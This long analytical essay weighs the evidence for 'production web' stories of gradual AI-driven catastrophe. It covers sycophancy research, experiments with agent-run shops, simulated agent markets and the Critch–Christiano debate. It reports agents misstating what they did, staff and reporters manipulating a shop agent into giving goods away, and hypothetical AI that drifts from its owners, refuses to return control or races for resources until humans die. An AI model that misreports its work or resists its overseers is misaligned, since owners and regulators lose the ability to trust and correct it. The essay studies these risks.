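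In the story, however, the email helper makes people afraid of giving offence, whereas flattery makes them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. Both could damage trust, but evidence that flattery does so doesn't show that fear of giving offence would. Cheng and colleagues also instructed their chatbot to flatter, so they did not test whether training on user approval would produce the same behaviour. OpenAI's account suggests that it can. Nobody in either case traced the effects all the way from the training signal through the changed advice to lasting distrust between people.

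### Would friends get the same advice?

Story 2b depends on many people getting the same advice. Language models do repeat themselves, though how much is in dispute. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. For time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets, and many rarer images followed. Time was one of the least varied topics, so the original example favoured the claim.

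Their other main objection is to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues had shown that answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions, which is not surprising. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the original similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well think of a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence does not establish that the "hivemind" is real, but that they have not settled the question.

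Repetition within one model matters most for Story 2b, since all the friends use the same bot. If the bot gave a certain piece of advice 80% of the time, and four friends asked it independently, all four would get that advice about 41% of the time. That would affect many groups, but repetition in metaphors is weak evidence about repetition in personal advice. Friends describe different jobs and worries, and a good adviser would account for them. Some of the models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues also tended to offer several metaphors at once, and a bot that offered several options would leave friends more room to differ.

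If the friends used different bots, they might still get the same bad advice. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. But some overlap would occur by chance if there were only a few wrong answers to choose from. The test questions also had right answers, unlike the question of whether someone should quit a job, which usually has no agreed answer.

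Sycophancy could work against the mechanism in Story 2b. *When the market asks no price* cites a test called ELEPHANT in which language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Two friends who quarrelled and consulted the same bot might each hear that they were right. By the same logic, the bot would encourage each friend to quit or stay depending on what that friend already wanted. It would push a group in one direction only if its members were already leaning that way, which makes mass resignations less likely than in the story and might make arguments between friends more common.

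The work on similarity also suggests an easier form of scope sensitivity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made a model's answers more varied without retraining. A developer could use this to spread advice across several reasonable options, even offline and without communication between copies. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the answers, so someone would still have to check that the less common advice was good.

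### Effects on groups and governments

There is very little evidence for the largest claims in these stories, which are about whole societies. OpenAI's first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so one model can certainly reach enough people for the effects in Stories 2b and 3a. But that figure is not evidence of what happened to those people's jobs or friendships. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates risks researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to check, not as "settled population-level harms".

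Adding up the effects on individuals would not show the effect on society. A small drop in each person's willingness to apologise might disappear within a week, or friends might talk each other out of it. It might also spread, if people who receive fewer apologies offer fewer themselves. Story 2b depends on friends reinforcing the bot's advice, and Story 3a depends on distrust spreading over years. An experiment with one conversation per person can't test either assumption.

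Cheng and colleagues recruited their participants individually, as did the developers in Story 2b, whose trial missed the problem. A better test would recruit whole groups of friends, give the bot to everyone in some groups and to only one member in others, and follow them all for several months. If people whose friends also had the bot changed jobs or fell out more often than the single users, the social part of the story would have some support. Researchers could do this with existing chatbots, but they would have to avoid steering anyone towards a decision as serious as leaving work.

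Story 3b would be much harder to test, because there are few governments and they have many reasons to trade or fight. The experiments give some reason to think that individual officials would like a mediator that told them they were right. But officials have superiors, and lawyers and parliaments usually examine a treaty before it takes effect. The story assumes that these people also fail to notice, or have come to rely on the same software.

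## Do today's AI agents fit the story?

Story 1b rests on at least six assumptions that people can begin to check against real systems. Some are about what software can do. Others are about whether companies will let software make their decisions, and whether those companies could then do without people. An AI agent that runs a shop well is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that shopkeepers are handing over their shops, let alone that the shops could survive without human customers.

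| Assumption | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Software can take over management | Partial support: agents run small shops, but they lose track of things and need a lot of human help |
| 2. Firms that keep human workers lose to firms that do not | Not established: many small firms use AI, but adoption figures do not show who wins |
| 3. Automated firms prefer to trade with one another | Indirect support: agents favour quick offers and AI-written text |
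| 4. Materials, energy, construction and transport can form a closed loop | Untested: nobody has built one, and agent-run shops depend on people for physical work |
| 5. Outsiders cannot audit the result | Untested with outsiders: the people who run the experiments can read the records |
| 6. The systems' goals come from imitating business leaders | Evidence against, as a description of current models |

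### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up founded in 2023, has put language-model agents in charge of several small businesses. These agents are language models with tools that let them carry out multi-step tasks. Andon Labs began with a small automated shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

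The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), newer models and better tools ended most of the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI chief executive named Seymour Cash was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers, because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling by then.

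The agents still had trouble with difficult customers. A US law of 1958 forbids contracts that fix the price of onions months ahead, but neither agent saw anything wrong with one until an employee told them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) also describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs gave its next agent much more freedom. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a bank card and instructions to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and turned down students of physics and computer science because they had no retail experience.

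After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about as much. The real loss is probably larger. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of rent and the AI bill come to $57,500. If the takings went into the same account, that leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, and Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from elsewhere. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* has the shop "down $62,000" after four months, which may confuse the money lost with the money left.)

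Luna's worst mistakes were in keeping track of its rules and the staff schedule. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before the lab prompted Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

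These results support a limited version of the assumption. Agents can do most of the separate tasks in a shop manager's job, but they do not yet combine them reliably over months. Better models may fix this, although a newer one did not obviously help in July. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, logged "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

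The losses are weaker evidence than they look, because many new shops lose money in their first months and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The management assistants in Story 1b also start with an easier task, advising companies that already have customers and experienced staff. A fairer test would give the software to half the branches of an established chain and compare their results with those of the other half after a year.

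Andon Labs handed over control to see what would happen, not because rivals forced it to, and it kept the power to intervene. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told the *New York Times* that the experiment proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control. In September 2026 the company nevertheless launched Pion, a platform that lets others try handing control to AI. A person sets the strategy, and a coordinating model assigns work to other models, which have access to email, telephones and bank accounts. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* that the projects on Pion were still losing money.

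### Firms that keep their people

Many more small firms use AI than rely on it. In a survey of members of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 76% used AI but only 14% said it was fully embedded in their core operations. The figures come from Business News This Week's *Blue Language Labs Launches MyOS Business for AI Agents*, a press release from a company that sells agent software. People who join a business programme may also be keener than average on new tools. "Fully embedded" could describe a firm whose staff use a chatbot every day but don't let it make decisions such as whom to hire.

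Story 1b could still be true even if AI did not raise firms' profits. If every firm in an industry automates and then cuts its prices, customers receive most of the gain and profits hardly change. Firms that automated would still be better off than any that didn't, because they would still be in business. Testing the assumption would require following competing firms to see whether those that kept their staff lost market share or closed more often, which adoption figures don't measure.

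Costs are a little more informative. Luna's AI bill was about $20,000 over five months, or $4,000 a month, which is probably somewhat less than a full-time shop manager in San Francisco would cost. But the shop also needs two or three employees, and Andon Labs spends time supervising Luna, so the shop poses little competitive threat to human-run shops at present. The story requires software and robots to replace the employees as well, at a price that human-run firms cannot match, and neither Project Vend nor Andon Market came close to testing that.

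### The first offer wins

According to Critch and Russell, companies under competitive pressure would close deals faster by choosing other automated companies as partners. An experiment by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), gives this idea some support, though they were studying something else. They built a simulated market in which every customer and business had an AI agent. The businesses were restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for sellers, messaged them, received offers and paid for one. One market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and another had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

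They scored each purchase by a simple formula:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

V is the order's value to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. An agent that buys tacos from a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer asked for therefore loses the whole price. When they gave the agents the three best-matching businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score.

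The agents did worse when they had more choice. As the list of search results in one market grew from three to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never took the third. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

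A human seller who takes an hour to answer would do very badly in a market where buyers tend to take the first acceptable offer, even if nobody programmed the buyers to prefer machines. This is close to the mechanism in Story 1b, but Bansal and colleagues did not include any human sellers, so they did not measure how much business people would lose. They note that others could use the same environment to study mixed markets. A useful version would give human and automated sellers the same goods and prices, then vary how quickly each replies.

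Another important difference is that companies in Story 1b gain from fast partners, while customers in the simulation lose because their agents ignore better offers that come later. An owner who noticed could make the agent wait for three offers before paying. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Someone ordering dinner may care about a quick reply, but a company signing a five-year contract for iron ore probably doesn't mind waiting a few days.

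Language models may also favour sellers who use language models. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which they would recommend to a client. They used 109 products and presented each pair in both orders, since some models tend to pick the first option. Depending on the model and the writing prompt, the models recommended the GPT-4 version 53% to 96% of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which was which, chose the GPT-4 version 28% of the time.

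This is a preference for a style of writing, which a human seller can get from a chatbot in a minute. It could put people who refuse to use AI at a disadvantage without excluding people from trade. There were few human judges, and the models are now old. More recently, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised a model's salary estimate by about 10%. But overrating AI as a career is different from preferring an automated supplier, so the finding adds little here.

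The technology that lets agents trade is developing faster than the evidence about what they prefer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that in November 2026 OpenAI began letting companies claim verified profiles in ChatGPT and run their own "Business Agents" there. A customer's assistant could in principle deal directly with such an agent, but each would still be acting for a person or a human-run company that wanted something.

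### Ore, power and trucks

Andon Labs' businesses are far from a closed loop. Their customers are people, who buy candles, books and greeting cards. An employee says much of Andon Market's stock comes from Amazon. People unlock the door, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* points out that even the lease legally required a human. Fortune (2026) quotes Petersson describing his businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but explains that they still hire people for physical work.

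Heavy industry has tended to automate in the opposite order. Mining companies have used driverless trucks in Western Australia for well over a decade, and the Japanese manufacturer FANUC uses robots to build robots. Machines do much of the physical work, while people plan, make repairs and decide what to produce. A company in the production web would have to automate both kinds of work at once. Progress on each is relevant, but putting an agent like Luna in charge of a driverless mine would not make the company self-sufficient, because people would still have to mend the trucks and supply the parts.

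The loop also has to include everything its members use. The "precision manufacturing" companies in Story 1b would presumably have to make the computer chips that all the companies run on. That would be difficult because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. A web that got 99% of its inputs from its own members could still stop if it couldn't get the remaining 1%.

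This makes the assumption hard to test with a single demonstration, but researchers could measure progress towards it. They might take one highly automated mine, list everything it used in a year, and estimate how much human work went into each item, then do the same for its suppliers and their suppliers. They could start with the tables economists already publish of what industries buy from one another. The loop would be closing if the amount of human work fell steadily along the whole chain, but a fall only at the mine might mean the work had moved to the company that repairs the trucks.

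### Records that people can read

Auditors in Story 1b learn little because they have no records they can understand, whereas today's agents leave many readable ones. Luna gives its employees instructions in ordinary English on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the lab's researchers evaluate the messages. An automatic check continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff if Luna breaks a rule. Outsiders know about the forgotten attendance policy because of this monitoring. In the second phase of Project Vend, employees sometimes found that Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent the night writing each other strange but readable messages about "eternal transcendence".

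Agents' own accounts of what they have done are less reliable than records. Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. An auditor would need the bank statements and the original messages, not just an interview with the manager. Human managers have more reason to lie, and auditors generally can't rely on interviewing them either.

This evidence all comes from organisations that examined their own experiments, with full access and a strong interest in finding mistakes. A regulator would have less access and less time for each company. Andon Market is also tiny, and thousands of agents making deals every second could produce far more readable text than anyone could read. Researchers could test this by hiding illegal payments in the records of a few agent-run companies, giving outside auditors those records along with the records of other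 such companies, and counting how many of the payments the auditors find as the number of transactions grows.

Even a readable record may not explain a decision. Bansal and colleagues had every message and payment in their market and could show clearly that agents took the first offer, but they could only suggest why. An auditor with similar records could establish who paid whom, but might not be able to tell what a company was trying to achieve. In Story 1b, both kinds of knowledge are missing. So far, only a company's aims are hard to determine, and the boards of directors in the story lack that knowledge when they wonder whether their companies still serve people.

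### How models get their goals

The companies in Story 1b learn their aims by copying business leaders, and training then makes their software better at pursuing those aims. Language models also begin with imitation, but of a much wider range of people. Developers show a model an enormous amount of text, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjust its parameters to make the right answer more likely. Executives wrote some of this text, but so did novelists, programmers and many other people. The resulting model can imitate many kinds of people and has no settled aim of running a company.

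Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI was using when an update made ChatGPT flatter people. Some of the scores used in reinforcement learning reflect what people prefer in a conversation. Others come from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The business goal generally comes last, in written instructions. Anthropic did not train a new model to be a shopkeeper, and Luna got its goal of making a profit from its instructions.

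The story is right that the resulting goals sit in large networks of parameters that people find hard to interpret, and that imitation comes before optimisation. It is wrong, at least for now, about whom the software imitates and what the developers reward, and this visibly affects how the agents behave. Anthropic suspects that many of the errors in Project Vend came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Luna's unlimited patience with late employees fits the same explanation, although forgetting its own policy probably contributed too. An agent that copied ambitious executives would presumably have refused requests more often.

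The kindness might not last if companies chose their models by profit. According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in some of his company's tests. A firm that kept the most profitable of several models could end up with one whose aims resemble those in Story 1b, even though nobody had trained it on the decisions of business leaders. Developers could also reward profit directly, without having a model imitate executives, by using profit in a simulated business as the score in reinforcement learning. Andon Labs already has a simulation called Vending-Bench for evaluating how well agents run a vending business, and developers could train models on that kind of score.

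## Does the story need misaligned AI?

In the production-web stories of 2021, people eventually find that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. Several researchers commenting on Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that this could be read as an ordinary story of faulty software, in which many companies bought AI that did not do what its owners wanted. Competition would then explain why the software spread so widely, but the remedy would be to build better software, and the idea of robust processes would add little. The post drew 64 comments, and much of the discussion is about this objection.

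### What would a loyal chief executive do?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories were not aligned with the goals of their own users and owners, so each system had an ordinary alignment failure of its own. She agreed that several AI systems could each serve a different user faithfully and still leave all the users worse off, but she didn't see that happening in the stories.

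Critch replied that this was exactly what he had in mind. He asked her to name a single decision that showed a system was badly misaligned with its owner, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made it.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered that the stories contain too few concrete decisions for anyone to do this. He asked about the decisions missing from version 1a. Why would a company maximise production if its AI was aligned with the shareholders? How would the company lose control of its resources, so that it could no longer pay them out? When the directors begin to wonder whom the company is serving, why doesn't the automated chief executive tell them? And when food and oxygen run short, why don't the machines work as hard to secure them as they do to build factories?

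Christiano accepted most of what Critch said about competition. A company with a loyal AI would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could. But competition only forces a company to produce, and doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. Suppose one of two equally efficient steelmakers spends its profits on more furnaces, while the other's owners eventually use theirs to buy farmland and clean water. The second steelmaker can be as automated as the first without its owners starving.

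Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Managers try to raise the value of the shares, which is different from benefiting the people who own them. For example, a factory could raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe. This weakens Christiano's premise somewhat, because an AI system that faithfully took over a manager's job might inherit the manager's narrow goal. But the objection does not explain why shareholders would keep that goal once they could see that it was killing them.

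### Boards that stop checking

Critch's fullest answer is a story about board meetings. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. These "alignment check-ins" take time and make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to act without the meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. Critch also points to antitrust law, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking it.

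Critch called such an AI "highly aligned" because it follows the board's instructions and keeps the directors satisfied with each decision, given the competition they face. Christiano called it misaligned. For him, standard examples of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve include a system that keeps people happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, and a system that takes someone's property and will not give it back when asked.

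The disagreement is partly about wording, but whether the AI would return control is a question of substance. If it would do so whenever the board asked, the directors could stop at any time and keep what the company had earned, so the story requires boards that never ask, even in a famine. If the AI would refuse, somebody built a system that disobeys its owners. Critch's account of the check-ins explains how the directors lose track of their company, but not why they cannot get it back.

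One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, an AI that skipped it would be only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If a check-in took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

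### Alignment as a number

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, or "scalar", that researchers can raise but will probably never make perfect. He considered it unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1, and gave an example:

$$1^{1{,}000{,}000} = 1 \qquad 0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

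The second result, for a chain of a million steps that each preserve 99.99% of what the previous step preserved, is practically zero. A series of AI systems that each design the next might work like this. But much more is preserved over fewer steps. Scott Alexander imagined a hundred layers of companies between a mine and its final customer, and at 99.99% per layer, about 99% of the customer's wishes would be preserved.

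Many errors don't multiply. If a company makes a million separate decisions and one in 10,000 goes wrong, it makes about 100 bad decisions and 999,900 good ones. Check-ins also keep errors from multiplying by correcting them before the next step can build on them. Critch's arithmetic is therefore a fair warning about long chains of decisions that nobody inspects, but it would not worry a company that could check its work occasionally.

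Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a single number, though he said the reality was probably messier. He objected that the systems in the story would score low. They do not deliver real resources to shareholders even approximately, so calling them slightly imperfect understates the failure.

A different commenter offered Critch a cleaner example, in which two powerful systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Both have learned in training to play Nash equilibria, where each makes its best reply to what the other is doing. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless race for resources, they could make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are mostly aligned.

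The example works better with many systems than with two. Suppose there are $n$ of them, and each one that joins the race destroys $1/n$ of everything humans value and gains an amount $g$ of extra control. Racing then pays for a single system if

$$0.1\,g > \frac{0.9}{n}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad g > \frac{9}{n}$$

With two systems, the extra control would have to be worth 4.5 for racing to be worthwhile, on a scale where all of human value is worth 1. With a hundred systems, 0.09 is enough. If all hundred race, their gains in control may largely cancel out, and they will have destroyed all of human value, to which they gave a weight of 0.9. This is a familiar commons problem, and it requires only a small flaw in each system.

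The commenter who proposed the example also saw two ways the ruinous equilibrium could be avoided. First, an AI that does whatever its human overseers would approve of on reflection would not play that equilibrium, since they would not approve of it. Second, systems that are bad at bargaining should also be bad at acquiring resources, so it would be odd if the world's most successful companies couldn't reach a deal they all wanted. Another commenter raised this second point by asking Critch why one automated chief executive, or several at once, wouldn't warn its board of the danger and start negotiating with the others.

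Kosoy made a related argument that once people can align one system with one user (single/single alignment), they can ask it to work out how AI systems should cooperate. She also argued that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research but found it plausible that the cooperation problem reduces to single/single alignment.

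Critch's best reply was that it is easier to bargain over simple objectives than complicated ones. Two companies can agree on a price for ore much more easily than they can write a contract that safeguards human values, which neither can define or measure. Companies would therefore get steadily better at cooperating on production while failing to cooperate on anything else. This is plausible for human values in general, but less so for the end of version 1a, because a limit on how much oxygen a factory may use is about as easy to write down as the price of ore.

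### What does it cost to keep human values?

Critch worried that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources would beat those that also care about, say, people's relationships with their children. Christiano thought the advantage would be tiny. In his example, if everyone on average saves 99% of their income and he saves only 95%, his share of the world will have fallen "by about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

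Under the simplest assumptions, he would do better than that. Suppose all income comes from investments, everyone earns the same return, and wealth therefore grows in proportion to the saving rate. The share that someone with saving rate $s$ still has at the end, as a fraction of the original share, is

$$10{,}000^{\,s/0.99\,-\,1}$$

If the saver puts away 95%, this comes to about 0.69. The share would fall by half only if the saver put away about 91.5%, or if the economy grew about 28-million-fold. Correcting the error helps Christiano's argument, since the cost is smaller than he said.

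| Saving rate | Growth of the saver's own wealth | Final share, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (the average) | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | about 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

People who save 95% spend five times as much of their income as the average, and still end up nearly 6,900 times richer. Someone who spends half of everything loses almost all of their influence over the economy but is about 105 times richer than before. Christiano thought people would need to spend very little to stay safe and keep their present quality of life. He also pointed out that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that a war could take far more from either. Low-tax countries might gain on the others, but he expected that to happen even more slowly.

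This is a good argument against the fear that people who spend some of their wealth on living will gradually lose everything to those who spend nothing. But it does not cover all the competition in Critch's stories, for at least three reasons.

In Critch's account, boards give up check-ins because the meetings slow the company down. They are therefore trying to protect the return on each dollar, which the example assumes is the same for everyone. Small differences in returns matter more. If two companies save equally but the careful one earns a tenth less on its investments, its share falls to about 40% over the same growth. If it earns half as much, its share falls to 1%, and if it loses every contract to a faster rival, it earns nothing.

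Some things, such as farmland, also do not become more plentiful as the economy grows. The 95% saver, now 6,900 times richer, can buy a great many robots. But if the price of farmland rises as fast as the economy, that saver can afford 31% less of it than before, and the 50% saver about 99% less. People who already own farmland could keep it, but everyone else's access would depend on prices or politics.

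Lastly, the example is about people who have savings. A worker who owns nothing and loses a job to a robot has no investments to grow, even if the robot does exactly what its owner wants. Christiano and Critch wrote about shareholders and humanity almost interchangeably, but most people own few shares.

### Two cultures and a faction

When pressed to say where the advantage came from, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a faction A′ begins to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet about it. A′ makes A more productive, for example by developing fully automated companies, and A starts to threaten B. By then, A's leaders can no longer restrain the faction, so B lets a similar one grow. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but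 the advantages add up over time.

In this version, the AI can be perfectly aligned with the members of A′, who don't much care whether humanity survives. They eventually lose control of their own existence too, "perhaps willfully, or perhaps carelessly". The fault then lies with some of the people rather than the machines, which is a real answer to Kosoy's objection. Critch wrote about such people again in 2024, when he discussed successionism.

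Christiano asked why A′ would win. People who love human flourishing can also invest for the future, so why would lovers of power do it better? Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence is often to copy or buy into whatever A′ is doing. A′-like organisations then multiply in both cultures, and they cooperate well because they share a simple goal. He took the point about cooperation from Wei Dai, another forum writer, who had suggested that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

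Christiano thought this contradicted the story. Companies in the production web compete with each other for profit, so they would not help other companies just because those companies also value production. He used the American and Chinese widget industries as an example. If American firms gave their best techniques to Chinese firms for free, they would lose money, and more selfish American firms would replace them. If they sold the techniques at a good price, they would be doing what the United States would want. The two industries do not join forces against the two countries in either case.

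Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but ordinary companies also make such deals, and their owners are usually pleased. Christiano was asking for cooperation that helps both companies but hurts their owners, and the thread doesn't contain a detailed example. Pollution would perhaps have been a better example, since two factories can harm everyone downstream without cooperating.

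Towards the end, Critch restated his view in terms closer to Christiano's. The web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part is aligned well enough with the people it deals with that they allow it "to continue operating". He thought the danger was in setting that standard too low. This is probably the clearest statement of the production-web idea in the discussion, and it is clearer than those in the original stories and the 2023 paper.

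### Would governments let it happen?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, looked at who would have the power to stop the web. He put the US economy at over $20 trillion, the United States with its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion, and China at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The world total seems to use a different price adjustment from the other figures, so the comparison probably understates these countries' share. Computing and AI are even more concentrated.

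Shulman wrote that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI would not lie to it about a coming catastrophe, AI advisers would tell leaders that they and everyone else in their countries were going to die. The leaders are few enough to strike a bargain, and their countries are rich enough to accept a large economic cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought the leaders would treat the danger more like nuclear war, which threatens them personally and soon, than like climate change.

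Shulman acknowledged that his argument would fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. The argument applies most directly to version 1c, which assumes that the major countries never agree on common rules. He gives reasons to think they would agree, at least once the threat was plain.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, and gave his own numbers first. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI safety this century, and gave the same figure for a more detailed scenario in which the race ends in involuntary human extinction. He gave a "world takeover" by a single power at most a 3% chance. Both estimates had dropped significantly over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation. These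 figures are personal judgements, but they show that he ranked the dangers differently from most people in the discussion, since he thought a catastrophe involving many parties was at least three times as likely as a takeover by one.

Shulman said the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with loyal AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to believe that competing boards of directors could do so without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. Reasonably good single/single alignment seemed to him to remove most of the risk, though he did not give a percentage.

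Another commenter similarly tried to defend the flash war scenario. In this version, leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are less competent than everyone believes. The systems make hair-trigger threats, tell their leaders about them, and sincerely advise that this is the safest policy. Then a threat is triggered, and the fighting moves too fast for people to step in. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that could not forecast the result. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

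This variant is more convincing than the production web because a war can kill everyone in an afternoon, before anyone learns from a mistake. The production web takes years, and during that time the advisers would have to keep misjudging the supply of water and oxygen while people were visibly running short.

### Two failures or one?

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper that discusses structural risks, summarised the story in his newsletter alongside Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Christiano had written his some months earlier and published it in April 2021, after Critch's post reminded him to. Christiano called the two stories "similar in many ways". Shah found both reasonable as descriptions of one plausible catastrophe, which people could see as a failure to coordinate or as a failure of alignment. He thought each failure made the story much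 more plausible, and that it would stop being very plausible if people fixed or greatly reduced either one.

Critch agreed with this. If Shah is right, the story does need some misaligned AI, but it needs bad coordination just as much, so Kosoy's objection is correct but does not refute the story. Shah guessed that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment. He added that the person's interest in a topic probably mattered more, and Critch endorsed that too, with "+10".

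Much of the heated disagreement in the thread was over this practical question. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making AI do what they want, since they profit from it, so he wanted new researchers to work on bargaining between companies and countries instead. He said he would change his mind if "trillion-dollar tech companies" stopped trying. Christiano replied that the companies in the story are trying, and failing. He also saw a tension between the story, in which companies adopt less reliable AI for speed, and Critch's earlier view that reliability largely decides when companies deploy a technology. Critch explained that reliability has to pass a threshold and that nobody tries to maximise it. By default, he expected companies to ask only whether a system was reliable enough to protect its own stakeholders' competitive advantage, not whether it was reliable enough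 for a cooperative world economy that keeps humanity alive.

One commenter thought the real disagreement was about a strategy he called "safety via constant vigilance". In this picture, AI systems pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval that differs a bit from what people want, and they do so without deceiving anyone. Institutions keep them in check by monitoring them closely and limiting competition. On this reading, Christiano thinks it is nearly always easier to fix the systems' goal, while Critch thinks better oversight is sometimes more realistic. In Christiano's story, people try vigilance and it works for a while, then fails catastrophically. The practical difference between the two stories would then be whether vigilance could prevent catastrophe.

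This explains why Critch stresses competition. Directors who skip their check-ins have given up on vigilance because their rivals had. To stay vigilant, the world would need something like the tolerable level of competition he called for in the post. Even then, the vigilance might not last, because the companies would have to slip past the people watching them only once.

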